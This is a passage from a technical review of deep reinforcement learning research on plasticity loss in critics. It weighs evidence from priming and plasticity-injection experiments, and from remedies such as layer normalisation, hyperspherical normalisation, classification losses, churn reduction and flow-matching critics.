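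The results for other decay schedules are puzzling. A squared version of the linear schedule scored 133, well below uniform sampling, and the researchers conclude that it discounts old data too aggressively. But the linear schedule with a decay time of only 20,000 steps discounts old data faster than the squared version does at 80,000, and it still scored 226. An exponential schedule scored 187. Its decay constant is listed as 1, and if that means one step, all but the last few transitions have the minimum weight, so the agent was sampling almost uniformly.

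A comparison with shrink-and-perturb, which scales a network's weights down and adds random noise to them, is more useful for separating the explanations. On humanoid-run, combining shrink-and-perturb with Sample Weight Decay gave the best result of all the methods tested. The share of new data and the condition of the weights may therefore be partly separate problems, although this evidence comes from a single task.

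### Early training in other networks

Early data can do lasting harm even in supervised learning, which involves no value estimates or replay buffer. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) studied data that arrive in portions and found that a network already trained on the earlier portion generalised worse than one trained from scratch, although both reached similar training losses. Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, point out that this can happen even when the earlier portion is a random sample of the same dataset.

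These networks could still fit their data, so the harm did not come from an inability to represent or learn the training labels. The earlier data did not have to be unusual to cause it. The result resembles Li and colleagues' finding with shuffled transitions, and it fits a bias towards a small first sample better than the conjecture about lost expressivity.

*Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Igl, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) found that changes early in training can permanently affect a network's internal representation and make it generalise worse. The paper's remedy, Iterated Relearning, repeatedly transfers the current policy to a fresh network, and it improved generalisation on the ProcGen and Multiroom benchmarks. The agents had no replay buffer, so unequal replay cannot explain the benefit, and the effect of early training must have been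 in the weights. However, the result concerns generalisation and does not show whether the old networks could still fit new data.

Harwani and Zheng (2026) provide the best support for a link with capacity in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*. They trained networks of different widths to classify small images. Some networks spent their first 30,000 updates on the real labels and others on fixed random labels. All then made 120,000 further updates, three quarters of them on the real labels and the rest on new random labels. Small networks ended with lower accuracy on the real labels if they had started with random ones. This gap shrank as width increased and almost disappeared in the largest networks.

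Small networks did well when the real labels came first, so their architecture had enough capacity. Starting with random labels apparently left less of that capacity for later learning, much as the conjecture requires. But by the end the networks had largely forgotten the random labels, so early data can impair later learning without dominating the final predictions. Harwani and Zheng also found that small networks reused more of the units that had been most active on the early data, but did not measure rank.

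They report a similar effect in language models with up to a billion parameters. Models first trained on code, mathematics, German or Finnish ended with a higher loss on English text than models that started with English. This comparison is weaker because the models that started with English got 2.3 times as many English updates in total. The largest model was trained on only about 0.7 billion bytes per stage, less than one byte per parameter, although the researchers consider each stage long enough for the models to converge.

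### Plasticity injection

To test whether an agent has lost the ability to learn, Nikishin and colleagues designed an intervention that restores fresh weights without changing the agent's predictions. They freeze the later layers of the network, $h_\theta$, and add two identical copies of those layers with new random weights. Only one copy, $h_{\theta'_1}$, continues to train:

$$h_\theta(x) + h_{\theta'_1}(x) - h_{\theta'_2}(x)$$

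Suppose the old layers output 18 and each new copy outputs 0.3. The prediction is still 18, because one copy's output is added and the other's is subtracted. If training then raises the output of the trainable copy to 3.1, the prediction becomes 20.8. Adding the copies leaves the number of trainable weights the same and, unlike a reset, does not suddenly change the agent's behaviour.

The researchers applied this to Double DQN on 57 Atari games, usually after 50 million of 200 million frames. In Phoenix, where the ordinary agent had stopped improving, injection doubled the final score. In Space Invaders, it made the agent improve faster late in training. It made no difference in Robotank, where the agent was still learning well, or in Assault, where the agent had stalled because it needed to start using an action that had not been useful before. The average benefit increased with replay ratio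 and learning rate, and decreased with network size.

Injection keeps the old predictions, including any errors the agent learned from early data. The gain in Phoenix therefore suggests that the old weights were hard to change, which supports the first step of the conjecture. With the usual Atari buffer of a million transitions, the earliest data had left the buffer long before the injection, so unequal sampling of them could not have been limiting the agent at that point. But the experiment does not show that the first transitions caused the loss of expressivity, which could have come from anything earlier in training.

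A smaller experiment removes both bootstrapping and replay. The researchers saved a policy every 10 million frames while an agent learned the game Up n Down, then collected states from each policy and computed Monte Carlo estimates of the states' values. A second network learned these value functions one after another, with 1,000 iterations for each. It reduced its error more and more slowly as the sequence went on, while a network with fresh weights for each policy could fit every value function. Successive value functions were related, as they are in a real agent, so this experiment is more relevant than those with random targets. Testing the conjecture would also require changing which policy came first and checking whether that affected the later fits.

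### When critics lose plasticity

If early data do special harm, the timing of the loss of expressivity should matter. In *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this by varying when DrQ-v2, a newer version of DrQ, used data augmentation, which trains the network on slightly altered copies of its images. Resets improved the agent greatly without augmentation, but helped little or did harm with it.

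Turning data augmentation off after the critic had recovered from its early loss of active units did not hurt learning, but turning it on after a long period without it did not rescue the agent. Ma and colleagues conclude that early plasticity loss is catastrophic and irrecoverable, whereas later loss is benign because the agent only needs to refine its value estimates for a single task. They attribute the early loss to bootstrapped targets that change rapidly while the agent has little data, most of it poor.

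"Irrecoverable" is too strong. Injecting plasticity into the critic after a million steps without augmentation improved performance substantially, while doing the same to the actor did not help. Evidently the agent's data were still good enough to learn from, and the main obstacle was in the critic's weights. This supports the first step of the conjecture and shows that the damage can occur early, but it does not show that the critic fitted old data better than new data.

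The researchers also used the timing to decide when to raise the replay ratio. They started at 0.5 and switched to 2 once the critic's share of active units stopped changing much, which happened between 550,000 and 1.2 million steps on quadruped-run. After 2 million steps on that task, this agent had an average return of 784, compared with 579 at a constant ratio of 0.5 and 417 at a constant ratio of 2. A high replay ratio therefore did much less harm later in training. Lost expressivity could explain this, but so could overfitting to a small buffer or early value divergence.

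In a repeat of the heavy priming experiment, with 2,000 transitions and 100,000 updates, priming severely damaged learning without data augmentation but did little harm with it. Augmentation makes the early data more varied and is also associated with more active units in the critic, so either overfitting or loss of expressivity could explain the result.

### Measuring rank and reliance on early data together

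No one seems to have measured rank and reliance on early data in the same agents. Ma and colleagues recorded feature rank, but not in their priming experiments. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy* reports the loss on data of different ages in some agents and the share of dormant units in others, but does not report rank. Hussing and colleagues came closest, with three priming runs in which srank fell and then recovered in some agents. However, the value estimates were diverging at the same time, and the runs included no agents primed on later data for comparison.

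A direct test would combine priming with plasticity injection. Researchers could prime some agents on the first 1,000 transitions of a recorded run and others on 1,000 transitions from later in the run, when the recorded agent was skilled, then inject plasticity into half of each group. All the agents would continue on the same recorded data, so none could collect better experience than the others. Suppose that, without injection, priming on early data lowers the final return by 300 points more than priming on later data does. If injection reduced this difference to 50, lost expressivity would be amplifying the effect of early data. If the difference stayed at 300, the harm from early data would have another cause. The critics would need normalised features to keep value divergence from obscuring the comparison, and measuring the rank of those features before and after injection would show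 whether rank is related to the effect.

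## What successful remedies reveal about the cause

Until someone runs such a test, much of the evidence about causes must come from remedies. A remedy's success does not confirm the cause it was aimed at, because nearly every remedy changes several things at once. The singular-value penalty also restrains the size of the features, InFeR may change how the agent explores, ReDo supplies fresh weights as well as active units, and a reset discards whatever was wrong with the weights. A remedy can also treat a symptom, or improve the agent in a way unrelated to the original fault. Failures are often more informative, because an agent that still fails after a suspected cause has been removed must have another problem.

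### Sixty-four versions of one agent

Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, checked whether remedies act on the problems they are meant to solve. They sorted nine remedies for SAC by purpose:

| Purpose | Remedies |
|---|---|
| Prevent overestimated values | Using the lower of two critics' estimates, or either of two methods that adjust this pessimism during training |
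| Regularise the network | Layer normalisation, spectral normalisation (which limits how far a layer can stretch its input) or weight decay |
| Preserve plasticity | Resets, SAM, or units that pass on positive and negative inputs separately |

Each agent used at most one remedy from each row, which gives 64 combinations. The researchers trained the agents on seven DeepMind Control tasks and seven MetaWorld tasks, in which a robot arm handles objects, at replay ratios of 2 and 16.

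A remedy for plasticity loss, overestimation or overfitting can also affect the other two problems. Layer normalisation, spectral normalisation and resets reduced overestimation more than the methods designed to reduce it. Adding those overestimation methods to an agent that already had network regularisation or resets often lowered its return. Resets also affected the measure of overfitting, the ratio of held-out to training TD error. The success of resets is therefore weak evidence that plasticity loss, rather than overestimation or overfitting, was limiting the agent's performance.

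The measure that best tracked return depended on the task. Overestimation had the strongest correlation with poor performance on MetaWorld and the non-dog Control tasks. On the dog tasks, the size of the critic's gradients was a better predictor, but its correlation with return had the opposite sign on the other Control tasks. These correlations pool all the agents and both replay ratios, so a remedy that raised return and reduced dormancy through separate mechanisms would make the two look connected.

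The best remedy varied too. Layer normalisation was essential on the dog tasks but did very poorly on MetaWorld, where spectral normalisation worked better. Weight decay did little alone but combined well with resets. With PPO, Juliani and Ash found that several remedies from other settings failed, while "regenerative" methods, which keep drawing the network back towards its initial condition, helped consistently. These results are hard to reconcile with a single fault common to all agents and tasks.

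### What layer normalisation changes

For each input, layer normalisation computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the $d$ activations in a layer and replaces each activation $h_i$ with

$$\hat h_i = \frac{h_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

After normalising, most networks apply a learned scale and shift. Without these, the normalised vector always has length $\sqrt d$, or about 22.6 for 512 units, however large the original activations were. If the last layer takes this vector as its input, large value estimates require large weights in that layer, as with Hussing and colleagues' normalised features. A researcher who blames value divergence for the loss of expressivity would want this property.

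But researchers with other theories could also have predicted the benefit. The normalised activations average zero, so some are positive for any given input, and a ReLU layer that follows cannot output all zeros, though a single unit can still output zero on every input. Dividing by $\sigma$ also shrinks the gradients when activations grow, which makes training steadier when targets change. We can't tell which of these effects matters from the success of layer normalisation alone.

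*Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2024) introduced BRO, a version of SAC whose critic has about 5 million weights, roughly seven times the usual number, with layer normalisation after each dense layer. BRO also uses weight decay, resets, more optimistic exploration and ten updates per environment step. After a million steps, it reached over 85 per cent of the maximum return on the Control tasks and over 90 per cent success on two other benchmarks. On seven dog and humanoid tasks, TD-MPC2 needed about 2.5 times as many steps to match BRO.

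The experiments on the dog tasks changed only BRO's architecture. Every row except the first is an average over training.

| Measure | BRO's network | Spectral normalisation | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final return | 763.5 | 73.5 | 167 |
| Size of gradients | 35.5 | 88 | 96,100 |
| Mean value estimate | 58 | 154 | 120,000 |
| TD error | 0.38 | 43,100 | 60,300,000 |

The plain network failed on every measure, so its results cannot be used to tell the explanations apart. The critic with spectral normalisation had moderate gradients and value estimates nearly 800 times smaller than the plain critic's, yet its return was less than half the plain critic's. Its estimates were still too large, since even a perfect score would be worth only 100 at a discount factor of 0.99, but preventing an explosion was clearly not enough for good performance. Nauman and colleagues conclude that a single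 cause is difficult to identify. The comparison does not include rank, so low rank could still have contributed.

*SimBa* offers another explanation for why normalised critics work. It estimates how strongly an untrained network favours simple functions by measuring how much of its output varies slowly with the input. Layer normalisation and residual connections both increased this preference, and architectures with a stronger preference earned higher returns on dog and humanoid tasks. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that simplification damages a critic. Both could be true if a preference for simple functions helps at the start of training and repeated simplification does harm later, but measurements of untrained networks cannot test this.

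### Fixing the size of weights and features

Layer normalisation does not stop the weights from growing, and growing weights reduce the effective learning rate. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with SimbaV2, a successor to SimBa. The network scales its features to length 1 and rescales its weight vectors to length 1 after every update. A step of 0.01 perpendicular to a weight vector then always turns it by about 0.6 degrees, but would turn a vector of length 10 by only 0.06 degrees. SimbaV2 also scales the rewards and predicts a probability distribution over a fixed range of returns.

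During training, the size of SimBa's weights, features and gradients fluctuated widely. Its effective learning rate rose in the earlier layers and fell in the output layers. In SimbaV2, these quantities stayed fairly steady. SimbaV2's average score over 57 control tasks at a replay ratio of 2 was 0.892, compared with 0.780 for SimBa and 0.554 for ordinary SAC.

On the hardest tasks, SimBa stopped improving at replay ratios of 1 or 2 unless it was reset. SimbaV2 kept improving up to a ratio of 8 without resets, and resets made it slightly worse. Keeping weights and features steady therefore seems to prevent most of the damage that resets repair. However, more updates raised the score over all 57 tasks only from 0.892 to 0.911, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap.

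A variant of SimbaV2 that kept the scaled rewards and the fixed range of returns but not the hyperspherical normalisation failed to improve at higher replay ratios. Its value estimates could not leave the fixed range, so unlimited value growth cannot explain the failure. SimbaV2's steadier learning rate is a likely reason for its advantage. Differences in feature rank could also explain it, because Lee and colleagues tracked the size of weights, features and gradients but not the singular values of the features.

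SimbaV2 may still need its learning rate to fall during training. Its score dropped to 0.863 without the decay, although the difference is within the margin of error. The drop is in the same direction as Lyle and colleagues' results for Rainbow on Atari.

### Classification in place of squared error

Lyle and colleagues had also found that predicting values by classification appeared to eliminate plasticity loss on a small image task. Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, tested classification in much larger networks. With $m$ bins centred on the values $z_i$ and predicted probabilities $\hat p_i$, the value estimate is $\sum_i \hat p_i z_i$. Training minimises the cross-entropy

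$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i \log \hat p_i$$

where the target probabilities $p_i$ come from the usual TD target. In the best version, HL-Gauss, a bell curve centred on that target spreads the probability over about six neighbouring bins. A slightly noisy target therefore produces nearly the same labels as a clean one. (The printed formula for a simpler version with two bins swaps their weights, so a target of 99.3 between bins at 99 and 100 would average 99.7.)

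HL-Gauss improved performance over squared error by about 30 per cent on single Atari games with large mixture-of-experts networks, and by 67 per cent on robotic manipulation. An agent that learned many Atari games at once scored 1.8 to 2.1 times as high with HL-Gauss as with squared error.

Classification changes the gradients as well as the treatment of noise. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient at the output is as large as the error, so an error of 280 gives a gradient of 280. With cross-entropy, the gradient at the output for bin $i$ is $\hat p_i - p_i$, which lies between −1 and 1. The network can also represent a large value without a large output, and its estimates cannot leave the range of the bins. The improvement could therefore support explanations based on noisy targets, large offsets or value divergence.

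Farebrother and colleagues attribute the benefit of classification mainly to better handling of noise and changing targets. Their chess result suggests that this explanation is incomplete. A network learned to predict evaluations from the chess engine Stockfish, and classification narrowed the performance gap between the network and the engine by 70 per cent. These targets did not depend on the network's own estimates, so classification seems to have benefits unrelated to bootstrapping.

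The benefit of classification also depends on the agent. When Nauman and colleagues tried HL-Gauss and another classification method in BRO, training became unstable and many runs did not finish. In SimbaV2, replacing classification with squared error lowered the average score from 0.892 to 0.846. The drop was large on MuJoCo (1.617 to 1.343), where reward sizes vary widely, but small on the dog and humanoid tasks (0.729 to 0.708). Classification may therefore help partly by handling differences in reward scale.

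### Reducing churn

An update on one batch of data also changes a network's predictions for inputs outside that batch. These unintended changes are churn. If an update moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, the churn at another input $\bar x$ is

$$C(\bar x) = f_{\theta'}(\bar x) - f_\theta(\bar x) \approx \nabla f_\theta(\bar x)^\top(\theta' - \theta)$$

A plain gradient step on a single input $x$ causes churn at another input $\bar x$, changing its value in proportion to the error at $x$ times the kernel $k(\bar x, x)$ from the analysis of value divergence. When an update raises the value used to compute its own target, that rise is churn. Churn is therefore part of how values diverge, and a remedy for either problem may also work on the other.

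*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes a cycle in which churn in the values and churn in the policy reinforce each other and bias later updates. In *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to agents that learn a series of tasks. They argue that the kernel matrix gradually loses rank, the gradients for different inputs become more alike, and each update then disturbs more of the other predictions. Their method, C-CHAIN, penalises changes in the predictions for a separate reference batch. It outperformed related methods in most of the 24 continual-learning environments tested.

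This is good evidence that reducing churn helps when tasks change. The rise in kernel rank is weaker evidence that higher rank caused the improvement, because C-CHAIN acts on the kernel directly. For example, if the gradients for two inputs each have length 1 and their dot product is 0.99, the kernel matrix has eigenvalues 1.99 and 0.01. If the penalty reduces the dot product to 0.1, the eigenvalues become 1.1 and 0.9. The penalty therefore improves the rank measure almost automatically, whether or not rank matters for learning. Tang and colleagues also show that C-CHAIN adjusts the size of the training steps, which could account for some of the improvement.

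Less churn is not always better. A table with one entry per state has no churn, but it cannot generalise. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues argued that TD learning makes a network's updates too local, which is the opposite problem to excessive churn. An agent needs updates to carry over to states where the same correction applies. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* mixes a fixed pathway with a learned one, in proportions that depend on the input, to try to reduce harmful churn.

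### Flow-matching critics

An ordinary critic calculates a value in one pass through the network. Agrawalla, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *floq*, proposed a critic that reaches the value through a series of corrections. It starts with a random number $z_0$ from a wide interval. At each step, a network $v_\theta$ receives the current number, the time $t$ (which runs from 0 to 1), the state and the action, and outputs a velocity. With $K$ steps,

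$$z_{k+1} = z_k + \frac{1}{K}\,v_\theta(z_k,\, k/K \mid s,a)$$

The final number $z_K$ is the value estimate. Adding up the velocities in this way is numerical integration.

Training uses an ordinary bootstrapped target $y$, except that the next state's value is an average over several random starting numbers. The method then draws a new starting number $z$ and a random time $t$, and trains the network at the corresponding point on the straight line from $z$ to $y$:

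$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z,t}\left[\Big(v_\theta\big((1-t)z + ty,\; t \mid s,a\big) - (y-z)\Big)^2\right]$$

Suppose the target is 20, the starting number is 4 and there are four steps. A perfectly trained network outputs a velocity of 16 each time, so the estimate moves through 8, 12, 16 and 20. At any point, the correct velocity is $(y-z_t)/(1-t)$, the remaining distance divided by the remaining time. If an error puts the estimate at 14 instead of 12 at the halfway point, the correct velocity becomes 12, and the last two steps correct the error by moving the estimate to 17 and then 20.

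Agrawalla and colleagues (2026) call this test-time recovery. They prove that the effect of faulty velocities on the final value shrinks as a power of $K$ if the velocity falls steeply enough as the current number rises. In practice, recovery is unreliable. When they ran the first quarter of the steps with an old copy of the network, success rose from 72 to 84 per cent on a task with two cubes but fell from 98 to 43 per cent in a maze for a humanoid robot.

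The first version of the 2025 flow-matching critic was no better than an ordinary critic because the network predicted the value directly, without using the current number $z$. The final design prevents this with a wide range of starting numbers and richer encodings of $z$ and $t$. On offline robot tasks from the OGBench benchmark, it performed nearly 1.8 times as well as ordinary critics. It also outperformed ensembles and residual networks that used the same amount of computation. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes adding integration steps as a new way to scale a critic, besides making it wider or training several.

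### How old features can fit new targets

The 2026 study proposes that a flow-matching critic can follow changing targets by combining its existing features differently, instead of overwriting them. The mathematical argument uses a linear velocity network. At step $j$, the network adds a feature term $\mathbf{u}_j^\top\mathbf{x}$ to the current number multiplied by a gain $g_j$. With step size $\alpha$, the average output over $n$ steps is

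$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\beta_j\,\mathbf{u}_j^\top\mathbf{x}, \qquad \beta_j = \alpha\prod_{k=j+1}^{n}(1+\alpha g_k)$$

when the starting numbers average zero. With two steps and $\alpha = 0.5$, feature terms of 10 and 20 and a second gain of 0 give a value of 15. If the second gain rises to 0.4, the first term's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and the value becomes 16. Neither feature has changed.

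The theorem contrasts this with an ordinary deep linear critic, which cannot change its output while all its feature matrices stay fixed. The comparison is limited because that critic has no other weights, whereas a normal critic with a trainable last layer can also reweight fixed features. Both kinds of critic must still learn any missing feature that a target requires, because reweighting only uses existing features. The theorem shows how a flow-matching critic could preserve its features, but only experiments can show whether it does so better than an ordinary one.

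In the layer-freezing tests, flow-matching critics mostly kept working, but ordinary critics collapsed. Residual and transformer critics also collapsed, so extra depth or a more modern architecture does not explain the difference. A flow-matching critic with a single integration step did better than an ordinary critic but was less stable than one with several steps.

In another test, the researchers kept the integration steps but trained each step to predict the final target instead of a velocity. The network again learned to ignore the current number, which made it little more than an ensemble, and performance fell to about the level of an ordinary critic. The advantage therefore depends on training the network to make corrections. Modelling the full distribution of returns is not necessary, since a version that did so performed no better on two tasks and worse on two others.

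During TD training, features in the second-to-last hidden layer shrank in flow-matching critics and grew in ordinary ones. The difference largely disappeared when the critics trained on Monte Carlo returns or bootstrapped only from recorded actions. This supports the view that shifting targets for unseen actions push the features to change. The features were measured after layer normalisation in both kinds of critic, so normalisation alone evidently does not make features reusable. However, a change in the features' size is weak evidence about their rank.

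The largest gains from flow-matching critics came at high replay ratios. The researchers trained agents online on four difficult OGBench tasks, starting with offline data in the buffer, and used the same policy, regulariser and tuning for both flow-matching and ordinary critics. At ratios up to 128, flow-matching critics reached roughly twice the final performance of ordinary critics and needed about a fifth as many environment steps. At ratios of 64 and 128, ordinary critics occasionally matched the final performance of flow-matching critics but learned less steadily. Flow-matching critics use more computation at the same replay ratio because each target requires several passes through the target network.

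Flow-matching critics succeed even though their targets change just as ordinary critics' targets do, so changing targets need not make a network's features less adaptable. Their success fits the theory that the damage comes from repeatedly rewriting features to follow the targets. But they also tolerated random noise in their targets better, which could have made their values more accurate and improved performance even if their features were no more adaptable.

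### Whether larger critics avoid the problem

Bu and colleagues' results with wide critics on Walker2d suggest that greater size can make an unnormalised critic worse. With normalisation and other regularisation, size usually helps. Nauman and colleagues trained BRO with critics of 0.55 million to 26 million weights at replay ratios from 1 to 15. The largest critic at a ratio of 1 clearly outperformed a small one at 15 and took a third of the time to train. Without resets, it nearly matched BRO with resets, so a large critic seems to need resets less.

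However, most of the improvement had come by about 5 million weights. The same architecture performed poorly in ordinary SAC, which lacks BRO's resets, weight decay and optimistic exploration. Enlarging the actor helped little and sometimes hurt performance, which suggests that the critic was the main bottleneck.

SimbaV2 provides newer evidence that the limit depends on the architecture. When Lee and colleagues increased the critic from 0.3 million to 17.8 million weights, both SimBa and SimbaV2 improved on the dog and humanoid tasks. On five hard HumanoidBench tasks, the two started at a similar level, but SimBa levelled off while SimbaV2 kept improving. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* likewise reports lower held-out error for larger networks. But adding capacity does not reliably help. In 2026, Feigenbaum and colleagues found that widening BBF lowered its score, despite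 its resets and weight decay.

Strong agents also have weaknesses that their average scores hide. BRO did not solve humanoid-run or acrobot-swingup within a million steps. SimbaV2's score of 0.729 on the dog and humanoid tasks was only slightly above SimBa's 0.706, and the intervals overlap. Layer normalisation can also reduce return somewhat, as it did in Bu and colleagues' Walker2d trial. Flow-matching critics made no meaningful progress on the four online OGBench tasks at a replay ratio of 1, so they still depend on reusing data heavily. BRO and SimbaV2 learned from joint positions and similar measurements, and both papers leave open how well their methods carry over to agents that learn from images.
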